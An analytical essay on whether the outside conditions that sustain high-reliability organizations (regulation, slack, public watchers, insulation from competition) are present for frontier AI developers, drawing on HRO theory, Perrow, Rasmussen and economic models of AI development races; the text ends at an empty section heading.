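# External conditions that sustain high reliability and their absence in the AI industry

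## Reliable organizations and the outside conditions they are said to need

A high-reliability organization (HRO) runs hazardous technology, faces a public demand that it never fail seriously, and almost never does. The standard examples are American air traffic control, the flight decks of US Navy aircraft carriers and the power operations of a large California utility. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study these organizations in the mid-1980s, and most later HRO research concerns their work habits, such as how crews check one another, who may stop an operation and how people talk about mistakes. But these organizations also answered to regulators or other public authorities, had outsiders watching them, and had no competitors that could take their customers by spending less on safety. Whether the habits can last without those outside conditions is a separate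 question that matters for any company that takes up a dangerous technology in a competitive market.

Most organizations improve by trial and error. A restaurant that serves a bad dish hears about it and changes the recipe. In *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), Todd La Porte, a political scientist and one of the project's founders, and Paula Consolini pointed out that some organizations dare not learn their main task this way, for fear that the first error will be the last trial. Such organizations have to learn to avoid failures they have never had. The sociologist Mathilde Bourrier writes in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organizations Project* (2011) that the failures the Berkeley group had in mind were so damaging that one could end a whole industry.

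(It can still learn small things by trial and error. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, describe carrier crews who work out by experiment how to park aircraft on their particular deck, and Navy manuals that amount to a record of past errors. What the crews cannot do is experiment with the main hazard.)

In April 1987 the Berkeley team was aboard the carrier USS *Enterprise* for its 250,000th arrested landing, in which a hook on the plane's tail catches a cable stretched across the deck. For each landing, separate teams must set four engines to match the weight and speed of the incoming plane. Setting them for too heavy a plane can tear out the hook, and setting them for too light a one can let the plane roll slowly off the end of the deck into the sea. Over about a million settings, the ship had no recorded case of losing an aircraft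 to a setting error. Experienced officers and chiefs guessed that the whole US fleet had made six or seven serious errors in twenty years. Rochlin and his colleagues put the rate of harmful, uncorrected errors at about one in a million, which they thought roughly equal to the chance of a mid-air collision on a domestic airline flight.

These numbers are impressive but somewhat uncertain. The fleet estimate rests on memory, and the Navy kept no record of wrong settings that somebody caught in time. A run without disasters also does not show that the risk is zero. If every setting carries the same small, independent chance *p* of disaster, the chance of getting through *n* settings unharmed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about e^(−*pn*), which does not fall below 5 percent until *p* reaches roughly 3/*n*. A million settings without a disaster are therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about three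 in a million. That is still a tight bound, and carriers can supply it only because they repeat the same act hundreds of times a day. Nobody can run a nuclear plant through a million chances of a meltdown, so for many hazardous organizations a good record is much weaker evidence of reliability.

### The theory that predicted failure

The sociologist Charles Perrow took the pessimistic side of the puzzle, developing normal accident theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. His *Normal Accidents* argues that accidents are inevitable in technologies that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts affect each other in ways that designers and operators did not foresee. In a tightly coupled system, a process must run its course once it starts, and nobody can isolate a failed component before it brings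 down others. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a dean can reverse a decision or find a substitute for an absent teacher. A nuclear plant has both properties. Perrow calls these accidents "normal" because they result from the nature of the system, even though they may be rare.

On this view, better management does not solve the problem, because tight coupling requires central control, complexity requires control by the people on the spot, and an organization cannot have both (summarized in Haavik, Antonsen and colleagues, 2019, *HRO and RE*). The Berkeley researchers replied that some organizations have both, at different times. An aircraft carrier has a steep chain of command, yet during flight operations the lowest-ranking sailor on deck has a duty to stop everything if he sees danger, and nobody punishes him if he is wrong.

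Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) argue in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the clean record of air traffic control does not refute Perrow, because engineers deliberately made the system loosely coupled. They divided the sky into sectors that barely interact, limited the handoffs between them, and kept planes far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. The paper also criticizes Perrow's theory, which ought to predict frequent accidents for nuclear weapons and airliners but does not fit the record of either. The engineering explanation seems right to me, but it does not explain why the wide spacing between planes lasts. The spacing reduces capacity, and somebody has to be willing to accept that loss year after year while nothing goes wrong.

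### How the group chose its cases

The Berkeley group picked three organizations that, to its knowledge, already met or beat the standard society set for them. According to Bourrier, these were the air traffic control system of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA); the electric operations and power generation departments of the Pacific Gas and Electric Company (PG&E); and the peacetime flight operations of two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, the *Enterprise* and the *Carl Vinson*. The group later added PG&E's nuclear plant at Diablo Canyon. It decided which organizations qualified before the fieldwork began and never intended to test a large sample.

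Methodologists call studying only organizations with good records "selecting on the dependent variable", and it limits what anyone can conclude. Researchers saw carrier crews constantly checking each other's work over several radio channels. This may be why the crews lose so few planes, but crews with bad records may do the same, and researchers can't find out without studying those crews too. Leveson and colleagues conclude that the observed practices may not be the cause of the good record and may not work in another organization. Karlene Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, her history of the project she helped found, concedes that most research in the field still selects this way.

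The critics aim this objection at the habits, but it applies equally to the outside conditions. All the original cases were government bodies or regulated utilities, and none had to compete for customers. The fieldwork therefore cannot show that reliability depends on such protection, just as it cannot show that reliability depends on cross-checking. Showing this would require comparing, for example, the same industry before and after it loses a protection, or firms with more spare money and firms with less.

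Roberts mentions two other limits. The group studied subunits, such as flight operations, without tracing how the larger organizations around them contributed, and it knew little of their history. In the 1930s controllers tracked planes with maps, blackboards and boat-shaped weights, and had no direct radio link to the pilots. The researchers arrived half a century later, after the system had developed, so they learned more about how an organization stays reliable than about how it becomes reliable.

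### A standard that society imposes

Bourrier writes that the founders of the HRO concept defined such an organization by its dealings with the institutions around it, not only by its carefulness. Society had to impose the norm of failure-free operation. Gene Rochlin, one of the founders, drew up six criteria in 1993, which Roberts reproduces, and three of them concern outsiders. The organization must stay reliable or lose permission to operate. It must also keep up the level of service that the public expects, so it cannot achieve safety by shutting down. And when either safety or service slips, outsiders notice and complain almost at once. The other three criteria describe how the organization works under these demands: it cannot easily trade safety against capacity, it avoids trial and error in its main task, and it has to manage a complicated technology in real time. Many dangerous organizations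 do not meet this standard, and the group never counted NASA as an HRO.

Rochlin disliked the label "high-reliability" because it sounded to him like a fixed grade that an organization had earned. He thought "reliability-seeking" was more accurate, since the group had observed a continuing effort. The distinction is useful for young industries, because a company with only a few years of operation can seek reliability but has too short a record to show that it has achieved it.

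Management writers then took up the idea but mostly dropped the outside conditions. The part that spread was a list of five habits from Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and a co-author: preoccupation with failure, reluctance to simplify, sensitivity to operations, commitment to resilience, and deference to expertise. The definition changed accordingly. *High reliability organisations*, a literature review from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, defines HROs by almost error-free performance under hazardous conditions, with no requirement that society forbid failure. It reports that operators of hazardous sites were trying to become HROs by changing their culture. Bourrier calls the looser usage a corruption of the original meaning, and both she and Roberts complain that "HRO" has become a marketing label.

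The habits spread more easily than the outside conditions because a manager can train staff to defer to expertise but cannot give her firm a regulator or remove its competitors.

### Four outside supports

La Porte later worked out a detailed list of the external properties that HROs share. Four conditions cover most of the ground.

The first condition is slack, meaning people, time, money, equipment or competing points of view beyond what routine output needs. Rochlin and colleagues followed one aircraft carrier whose pre-deployment training the Navy had cut by two weeks to save money. The crew had to finish training during a demanding ocean exercise. It succeeded, but the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher.

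The second outside condition is oversight by regulators. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 made the US government responsible for certifying aircraft and licensing pilots, so airlines could no longer rely on their own judgment alone that their planes and crews were fit to fly.

Public watchers are outsiders without regulatory power who scrutinize an organization, such as local groups, journalists, oversight committees, and independent researchers. Diablo Canyon had to deal with the politics of the surrounding community as well as with PG&E's regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission.

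The last condition is insulation from competition, which lets an organization spend on safety without losing customers to a rival. PG&E was a regulated monopoly in the 1980s, so a household in its territory could not switch to a cheaper utility that spent less on maintaining its reactors. The Navy was publicly funded and had no customers.

These conditions overlap, so it is hard to tell which of them sustains reliability. A regulated monopoly, for example, has a regulator whose hearings give local critics a place to speak. But no one condition guarantees the others, as the Navy had no commercial rival and still cut the two weeks.

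Leveson and colleagues think the original cases were also sheltered in other ways. In peacetime, they argue, getting planes up and down safely is the whole purpose of carrier flight operations, so putting safety first is easy, and commanders lose little by canceling flights in bad weather. The technology was also old and well understood, whereas companies that must compete on innovation cannot keep the same technology for decades. Rochlin and colleagues describe less sheltered conditions, with a crew that turns over almost completely every forty months, equipment at the edge of its capability, and constant argument between safety and the demands of the flight schedule. Both descriptions are probably partly right. The carriers did face pressure for output, but it came from budgets and training schedules, and no competitor was ready to take over their mission if they slowed down.

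### The question for AI companies

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They compete to sell access to their models and replace the technology every few months. Several have published a safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards required for particular model capabilities. Each company writes its own framework and can change it unless a law says otherwise.

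An AI developer could adopt all five of Weick and Sutcliffe's habits. It could reward engineers who report mistakes, and let a junior employee halt a training run as a deck hand can halt a landing on an aircraft carrier. But each halt would lose it time against its rivals, and none of the organizations in the Berkeley cases faced that problem. The cases therefore don't show whether a company under commercial competition can keep such a culture without the outside supports, or whether the culture wears away once it becomes a competitive disadvantage.

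## Organization theory: how outside support is supposed to produce reliability

La Porte's list of external properties, set out in *High Reliability Organizations* (1996), includes a governing structure above the operating unit, visibility to overseers, stakeholder groups in the governing bodies and in the organization itself, protected boundaries, and channels for timely and credible information. He returned to the subject after the attacks of September 2001 in *Airport Security, High Reliability, and the Problem of Rationality* (2002), written with H. George Frederickson, a scholar of public administration. These properties can prevent accidents only by changing what managers and crews do, since admirals and regulators do not set the arresting gear themselves.

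A governing structure helps when the people at the top will have to answer for a disaster, because they then have a reason to ask about safety beforehand, and a manager who wants to stop work can expect their support. It fails when the governing body mainly rewards output. NASA had plenty of outside governance, but it pushed the agency toward more flights. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) cites an account of the Space Shuttle program in which more flights made it easier to win funding, so managers sped up the launch schedule and left less time for maintenance and testing.

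Visibility deters shortcuts by making the penalty come sooner. A skipped inspection may cause an accident in twenty years or never, so the risk of an accident is a weak deterrent for a manager who will change jobs in three years. The prospect of an inspector asking about it next week is a much stronger one.

Stakeholder groups bring in people who would suffer from an accident and gain little from the savings that led to it. Airline pilots are an example, because they ride in the planes that air traffic controllers keep apart. Pilots who sit on a governing body can object to a cost cut before it takes effect, and if they also work inside the organization, they know which cuts matter.

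Protected boundaries keep outside disturbances away from the people doing the dangerous work. The sociologist James Thompson argued in *Organizations in Action* (1967) that organizations try to seal off their technical core in this way. A manager deals with a threatened budget cut or a politician's phone call, and the crew on shift keeps following its procedures. Insulation from competition similarly protects the crew from commercial pressure.

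The information channels matter because overseers act on their picture of an operation, which may be wrong. Leveson and colleagues treat safety as a control problem running from the legislature down to the operator. Each level imposes limits on the level below and needs reports back to know whether those limits are being followed. They give the example of a health minister who has received no reports of bad water in a town, believes the supply is better than it is, and decides accordingly. Timely reports would correct him sooner, and credible ones would give him a reason to act.

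These properties can work against each other. A strong boundary protects crews from meddling, but it also makes it easier to hide things. Some organizations also seem to manage without every property on La Porte's list, which is a reason not to read it as a set of necessary conditions. One example is SUBSAFE, a US Navy program that protects submarines against flooding. Leveson and colleagues report that in its 45 years the Navy had lost no submarine in the program through a failure of hull integrity. SUBSAFE has a strict chain of command and no competitors, but it works out of the public eye. Its task is unusually narrow, so it is only weak evidence that organizations can do without public visibility.

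### Why slack should prevent accidents

Slack is the main link between the outside conditions and the daily work. Richard Cyert and James March introduced it into the theory of the firm in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They treated a firm as a coalition of workers, managers, investors and suppliers, and defined slack as the resources left over after the firm has paid each of them just enough to stay. The slack that builds up in good years cushions the firm in bad ones. It also lets people with conflicting goals avoid a fight, because a firm with money to spare can satisfy both the production manager and the maintenance chief.

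Slack makes it practical for a hazardous organization to stop an operation. A plant with a spare pump can take a doubtful one out of service and keep running, and a control room with an extra shift can send a tired operator home. Leveson and colleagues point out that peacetime carriers have many ways to delay or divert a plane. A junior sailor can therefore safely call off a landing without knowing the wider situation, because the plane goes back up into nearly empty sky. At a busy airport the same decision can be dangerous. They mention pilots who broke off a landing and came too close to an aircraft taking off from a perpendicular runway. Pilots still need the right to abort, but the airport has to provide enough room for them to do so safely.

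Paul Schulman, a political scientist in the Berkeley group, studied the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in *The Negotiated Order of Organizational Reliability* (1993). He drew attention to conceptual slack, a lasting difference of view among an organization's members about how their technology works and what might be going wrong with it. If a pump vibrates, for example, the mechanics may suspect a worn bearing while the operators suspect the flow of water. An organization with conceptual slack keeps considering both explanations until somebody has evidence against one of them.

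Spare resources protect against failures that somebody anticipated, such as a pump breaking down, while conceptual slack protects against a mistaken idea of why pumps break down. If that idea is wrong, the spare pump may fail for the same reason as the first. An organization can have plenty of one kind of protection and little of the other. Conceptual slack also lengthens meetings and slows decisions, and a crew may need to act on a single view during an emergency.

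Efficiency drives tend to remove slack first because routine output does not depend on it. Dismissing production workers reduces output at once, but dismissing a second maintenance team leaves output unchanged, and the savings appear in the next accounts. The cut makes a rare accident more likely, but nobody can observe that change in probability. Suppose it doubles the yearly chance of a serious accident from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500. The organization still has a 98 percent chance of avoiding one for the next ten years, so the manager who made the cut will probably appear to have been right. Conceptual slack is even more vulnerable because it has no budget line, and an engineer who disagrees with her colleagues can appear to be duplicating their work.

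(This doesn't make every efficiency drive reckless. Cyert and March's slack also includes overpaid executives and comfortable offices, and cutting those makes nobody less safe.)

Leveson and colleagues offer some evidence that cutting safety margins may not save much time or money. They simulated the tradeoffs between schedule, budget and safety in NASA's program to return people to the Moon. In the simulation, attempts to speed up development shortened the schedule by less than 2 percent, mostly because hurried work had to be redone, and badly damaged the safety of the design. Early attention to safety improved both the schedule and the budget. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions about rework, so they are weaker evidence than measured results. But the managers who saw them were surprised, and if they had not realized how little time haste saved and how much it harmed safety,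 self-interest would not have led them to protect slack.

### The funding paradox

Frederickson and La Porte identified a related problem in how governments fund reliability. Outsiders can't see the accidents that an agency prevents. Karl Weick made the same point when he called reliability a "dynamic non-event", meaning that people work continually to make sure nothing happens. After enough years without an accident, a legislator can reasonably ask why the agency needs so much money. If the legislature cuts the budget and the agency then fails, the legislature restores the money.

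Airport screening shows how lopsided the evidence about safety spending is. Passengers notice the queue every day, and travelers and airlines complain about it, but they never see the attacks that screeners deterred. People therefore have a reason to cut spending every day, but get a reason to increase it only after a disaster.

The paradox matters here because a public budget is supposed to protect the organization. It does remove competitors who could take the organization's customers, but it leaves the organization dependent on people who judge it by visible events. La Porte's other properties could help, because an overseer who regularly sees near misses and overdue repairs has a reason to maintain funding in a year without accidents, unlike one who receives only the accident count.

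### Rasmussen's drift model

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen described how these pressures combine in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured an organization's way of working as a point moving inside a space with three edges. The edges mark where the organization goes broke, where the staff has more work than it can bear, and where the operation is no longer safe.

Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and workers find easier ways to do the job to avoid overload. Both pressures tend to move the organization toward the edge of safe operation. People also vary their methods a little from day to day, so the organization's position is always shifting, and the two pressures determine which variations last.

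Suppose that a crew under time pressure skips one of two independent checks. The other check catches the errors, so the shorter procedure becomes normal. Later somebody drops the second check too, perhaps without knowing that the first has gone. Each step is a sensible response to local conditions, and the defenses that keep the system safe also hide how far practice has drifted. Leveson and colleagues, building on Rasmussen's work, write that the foundation for an accident may be laid years ahead, and that if one event had not triggered it, another would have. Many accident inquiries describe a history of this kind.

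Rasmussen drew a diagram and not an equation, but the idea fits on one line. Let *m* be the remaining safety margin, *c* the pressure from cost, *w* the pressure from workload, and *s* the push back toward safety. Then

d*m*/d*t* = *s* − (*c* + *w*),

and the margin shrinks whenever *c* + *w* is greater than *s*. Insulation from competition lowers *c*, and spare staff lower *w*. Regulators and public watchers raise *s*. Weick and Sutcliffe's five habits also raise *s*, but a company has to keep them up against whatever *c* its market imposes. A safety campaign raises *s* only while it lasts. Rasmussen therefore put less faith in campaigns than in making the edge visible, so that people can see how close they are and learn to work near it.

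### The case against

The political scientist Scott Sagan turned these disagreements into a formal debate with *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents and near accidents with American nuclear weapons. He called the Berkeley group optimists and Perrow a pessimist, and his own view was closer to Perrow's. But he credited the optimists with the plausible belief that good design and management can compensate for human frailties, in a passage quoted in *High reliability organizations*, a 2019 post on the blog *Understanding Society*.

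Sagan and Perrow doubted that organizations would use good design for that purpose. Organizations also want money, autonomy and a good reputation, and their parts compete with one another. Reporting a near miss may damage an officer's career and his unit, so he has a reason to omit it or play it down. His superiors have similar reasons when they report to civilians. This objection applies most strongly to the outside supports, because overseers get most of their information from the people they oversee. A channel meant for credible information can also carry a flattering account. Regulators have goals of their own too, and after years of close contact they may come to see the industry's interests as theirs (regulatory capture). In Rasmussen's picture, *s* could then be large on paper but close to zero in practice.

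Another objection is that redundancy, having a backup for every important part or person, may improve reliability less than expected and can itself cause accidents. If each of two checks misses a fault 1 time in 100, and their failures are independent, both miss it 1 time in 10,000. But if a tenth of the failures come from a shared cause, such as a wrong manual, both miss it about 1 time in 900. Backups also add parts that can fail, and they tempt people to take risks. Dulac and colleagues recount Perrow's example of the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. In 1966 a piece of zirconium, installed as an extra safety feature, broke loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

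The same reasoning applies to overseers. Leveson and colleagues cite the psychologist Jacques Leplat's finding that accidents are most likely where two controllers share responsibility for one process. Each can assume that the other has acted. Adding a second regulator, or a committee to watch the first, may therefore help less than it seems. Leveson and colleagues don't think this makes accidents inevitable, because engineers can often remove a hazard or simplify the system without adding backups, for example by replacing a dangerous material with a harmless one.

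Their own main objection is that reliability and safety are different properties. A part is reliable if it meets its specification, and a system is safe if it causes no unacceptable losses. NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed although every part worked as specified. The software treated a stray signal from the unfolding landing legs as touchdown, as its designers had specified, and shut off the engines too early. A chemical plant can also reliably make chemicals while poisoning its neighbors.

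Rochlin's criteria require a high-reliability organization to maintain both its service and its safety, but the public notices lapses in service much more easily. Electricity customers know about a blackout within seconds, but they can't see a power plant's safety margin. Outside demand for reliability can therefore add to production pressure.

### What the Berkeley group replied

La Porte denied that there were two rival theories. Bourrier reports that in 1994 La Porte called his group's research a follow-up to Perrow's, and that Perrow rejected the connection. Roberts had earlier complained that Perrow looked at these organizations as an engineer would, rather than as a sociologist. Perrow accused the group of getting too close to the people it studied and losing its objectivity.

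Both sides had a problem with their evidence. Perrow and Sagan worked largely from documents written after something had gone wrong, which are a poor guide to how often people correct problems. The Berkeley researchers watched people at work, but in organizations that had agreed to be studied and so may not have been typical.

The group has a fairly good answer to the charge that it confused reliability with safety. Its founders were interested in organizations that avoid catastrophe, and by that standard the loss of the Mars lander was a failure even if its parts met their specifications. Part of the dispute is therefore about what "reliability" means. The remaining objection is that cross-checking people's work will not reveal a flaw in a design they are all carrying out faithfully. The group's best response is conceptual slack, which keeps people around who doubt the design.

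None of these replies deals with the possibility that overseers are deceived or captured. Outside supports explain reliability only if the outsiders know what is going on and care more about safety than about avoiding trouble, and the theory gives no reason to expect this in general.

### Which claims could be tested

The broad theories are very hard to test. Leveson and colleagues ask whether a plane crash would show that Perrow is right, or whether a falling number of crashes would show that his opponents are. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have judged how complex and tightly coupled some systems were partly from how often they had accidents, which would make his prediction almost impossible to disprove. Roberts once proposed to call an organization highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. Dulac and colleagues reply that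 a hazardous activity offers a chance of failure every second, so an organization with daily accidents might count as highly reliable. They would instead compare accident rates for the same activity over the same period, and they note that the rate for carrier landings is fairly high.

Narrower claims are easier to check. If the funding paradox is real, safety budgets should shrink as time passes after an accident and jump after the next one, which researchers can check in public accounts. Comparing an industry before and after it loses its protection from competition is harder, because something else may improve safety at the same time. Comparing sites with more and less slack can also mislead, since a well-staffed site may look worse simply because its staff report more near misses.

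Drift must be studied more carefully, because anyone who works backward from an accident will find a series of small departures from standards that led to it, and may find just as many at a plant that never had an accident. A fair test would record overtime, overdue maintenance and waived checks at many sites in advance, and then see which sites have accidents. Deception of overseers is even harder to study, because researchers can't count deceptions that are never discovered. They can mostly study cases where the deception was discovered, by comparing what an organization told its regulator with what investigators later found.

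## Economic models and laboratory games: when competition lowers safety

Economists ask a narrower question than the organization theorists, namely what a firm gains or loses by making its product a little safer. A firm weighs only the part of an accident's harm that it would have to bear itself. It wins business through safety only if customers can tell that the product is safer. Safety also takes time, and lost time costs more when a rival can use it to take customers. A firm that cares only about money therefore takes a precaution if

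Δ*p* × *L* + *R* > *D*,

where Δ*p* is the fall in the chance of an accident, *L* is the loss that the firm itself would bear, *R* is the extra business from customers who notice the precaution, and *D* is the cost of the delay.

Competition raises both *R* and *D*. A monopolist gains little from impressing its customers and loses little by making them wait, because they have nowhere else to go. Competition may increase safety where buyers can see it. Car buyers can look up crash-test ratings, so a manufacturer can win sales with a stronger frame. But airline passengers can't inspect maintenance logs, so an airline can spend less on maintenance and cut its fares without losing their trust until a plane crashes.

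### A worked example

In an example with invented figures, a company is ready to release a new product. Another month of testing would cut the chance of a serious accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. The accident would cost society $50 billion, of which the company would bear $20 billion, because that is all it is worth. The delay would cost the company $100 million if no rival gains from it and $300 million if one does.

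| | Expected loss avoided by waiting | Cost of waiting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheltered firm | 1% of $20 billion = $200 million | $100 million | Waits |
| Racing firm | 1% of $20 billion = $200 million | $300 million | Releases now |
| Racing firm, under a rule that makes both firms wait | 1% of $20 billion = $200 million | $100 million | Waits |

Society avoids an expected loss of $500 million (1 percent of $50 billion) if the company waits. The racing firm still releases the product, although its managers know the risk as well as the sheltered firm's managers do. Waiting would cost the racing firm an extra $200 million, but society doesn't lose this money because it goes to the rival. A rule that binds both firms removes this extra cost and leaves each firm $100 million better off than if both had rushed.

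*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that competitive pressure could lead each AI company to underinvest in safety. It describes this as a collective action problem, which the companies may have to solve together to develop AI responsibly.

The racing firm would also wait if it had to bear more than $30 billion of the harm, or if customers noticed the extra testing and brought it another $150 million of business. But insulation from competition isn't always enough to make a firm wait. A sheltered firm worth only $5 billion would not, since waiting would cost $100 million and avoid an expected loss of just $50 million.

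### Liability and reputation

The small firm's decision results from limited liability. A company's owners can lose only what they have invested, so a court can't make the company pay for harm beyond its assets. Economists call a company that can't pay for the harm it causes "judgment-proof". A law making the company in the example liable for the full $50 billion would not change its decision, because it could still lose only $20 billion. A company close to bankruptcy has even less to lose, which is one reason to look for a link between airlines' profits and their accidents.

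*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that a firm can be too cautious if it bears all the harm it causes. A firm with no competitor captures only part of the benefit of its product, because its customers gain as well. Its incentives match society's if its share of the harm equals its share of the benefit, so a firm that keeps a quarter of the benefit should bear a quarter of the harm.

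Choi and his colleagues then add a rival. Each of two firms can deploy an AI system now, or test it privately and deploy later, and a firm that deploys first wins a larger market share. Both may deploy too early even if liability is set correctly. This is more likely when the first-mover advantage is large, or when the two technologies are so similar that both will probably turn out safe or both unsafe. If private testing is unreliable, each firm may instead wait for the other to deploy and reveal whether the technology is safe, so fewer firms deploy than would be best for them jointly. Where governments can't reduce the first-mover advantage, the economists see a case for direct regulation based on risk assessments.

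Reputation is the other incentive that could work without a regulator. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler argued in 1981 that a seller keeps its promises about quality if customers pay a premium for its good name and the premiums it would lose by cheating are worth more than the savings. This incentive works well for restaurant quality but poorly for preventing rare disasters. Skipping a month of testing, like dismissing a second maintenance team, usually has no visible result, so customers can hardly tell a careful company from a careless one. Price competition also shrinks the premium, so a firm that cheats has less to lose.

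A disaster can also damage firms that did not cause it. Engelhardt and Maurer, in *Industry Self-governance and National Security*, consider makers of tools with both civilian and military uses, and assume that a disaster brings legal liability for the maker and a regulatory backlash against the industry. The backlash gives each firm a reason to worry about its rivals' safety. It gives the firm a weaker reason to improve its own safety, because the firm pays for its precautions alone but shares the benefit with everyone else.

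### Models of an AI race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's system then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

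Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the trailing team can overtake only by setting its own at *s* − Δ or lower, so winning is worth at most *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The trailing team prefers to let the leader win as long as *s* is no greater than Δ/*e*, so that is the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40 percent. If each team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, *e* is 1 and the chance rises to 70 percent. If the teams are tied, neither takes any precautions.

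Armstrong and his co-authors concluded that more teams and more enmity can increase the danger, especially when cutting corners matters more than skill. They also found, to their surprise, that the danger grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities. Emery-Xu reports in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* that public information is usually safer than private information, except in highly decisive races, where a small lead settles who wins. These results are compatible because Armstrong's model is a highly decisive race, in which the highest score always wins.

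*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a bleaker case. A catastrophe would harm a racer equally whether it or a rival caused it, so the harm cancels out when the racer compares going first with going second, and only the prize differs. The harm cancels out exactly only if the racer's own haste doesn't change the chance of a catastrophe, which is a strong assumption for a company with a large share of the world's most capable systems.

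*To regulate or not* (2019), by the computer scientist The Anh Han and colleagues, models when governments should regulate such a race. Safe players pay a cost and advance at speed 1, while unsafe players pay nothing, advance faster and run a personal risk *p* of losing everything. A simplified version with a large prize shows how regulation could do harm. Suppose unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast and players who make the same choice split the prize. Two unsafe players then earn more per year than two safe ones if 1.5 × (1 − *p*) is greater than 1, or *p* is below 33 percent. Yet a player who thinks the rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe will choose to be unsafe at any risk up to 78 percent. A rule requiring safety therefore helps the players when the risk is between 33 and 78 percent. Below that range it slows progress that is worth the risk, and above it the players choose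 safety anyway.

This argument counts only the players' own losses. If an accident also hurt bystanders, the range in which regulation helps would start lower, perhaps close to zero. Han and his colleagues reached a similar conclusion about penalties in *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020). Highly effective punishment of unsafe players can suppress useful innovation, so they suggest rewarding safe players when the size of the risk is still unknown.

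### The Chicago model and its rivals

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of arriving first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises.

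The model also has a critical number of firms, below which each firm expects to gain from AGI. Above it, a firm expects AGI to do it more harm than good but races anyway, because it would suffer from a rival's catastrophe even if it dropped out. Extra resources always speed up AGI, but they lower the risk when there are fewer firms than this critical number and raise it when there are more. Limits on computing power could therefore raise the risk in an industry with few firms.

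Based on the model, Dziuda recommends limiting the number of competitors and then giving those that remain enough support to pursue both safety and capability (Harris School of Public Policy, 2026). A cautious government project could also help, partly by inducing private firms to slow down. Binding promises to go slower can too, since rivals respond by slowing down. The economists add that a company asking for regulation may be acting in its own interest, because a common rule frees it from pressure to match its rivals.

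A year earlier, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In its model, players push an activity toward an unknown threshold beyond which everyone's survival is at risk. The danger appears as soon as there are two competitors, but each additional one makes the players less reckless, plausibly because the prize justifies less risk to each player when more of them share the chance of winning. Whether more competitors mean more danger therefore depends on how a model represents the risk, and the two models agree only that having any competitor at all matters.

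The models also differ on whether one company can slow a race by restraining itself. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs during a "takeoff", the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Whether the other labs slow down when one does depends on how large the winner's prize is compared with what every surviving lab keeps. In Gan's main case, a little restraint by one lab has no effect on its rivals, and a lot makes them slow only part of the way. Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, so it doesn't slow the race in the model.

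Gan's model extends the worked example to many firms. A lab accepts another month of delay only if this reduces cumulative hazard (the monthly risks added up) by enough. For *N* labs the required reduction is

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. The first term contains *N* because each lab counts only one *N*th of the hazard it creates. The second is the business that a lab could take from its rivals. With three labs, *r* = 0.0025, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the threshold is about 0.083, while labs under a common rule would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.0025. Racing labs get through the takeoff in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and labs under the common rule take 69 months with a 6 percent chance.

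These percentages are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose κ so that the racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. The model can't show that competition makes real labs fast, because Gan assumed this when setting the numbers. The results also depend on how much delay is possible. If the common rule could postpone arrival by at most a year, the chance of catastrophe would still be 47 percent.

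A model of this kind can show that a well-informed, well-meaning manager could still cut safety, and which facts would change that manager's decision. Whether a real company is in that position depends on quantities that outsiders rarely know, such as how many customers it would lose in a month. In some models, rivals can also restrain themselves. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can choose to advance no faster than a rising safety threshold. If they are slightly past it, they gain more by pausing until safety catches up than by racing on, but if they are far past it, the pause would be so long that they gain more by racing. According to Gan's summary, such restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities, which is an argument for outside inspection.

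### Playing the race for money

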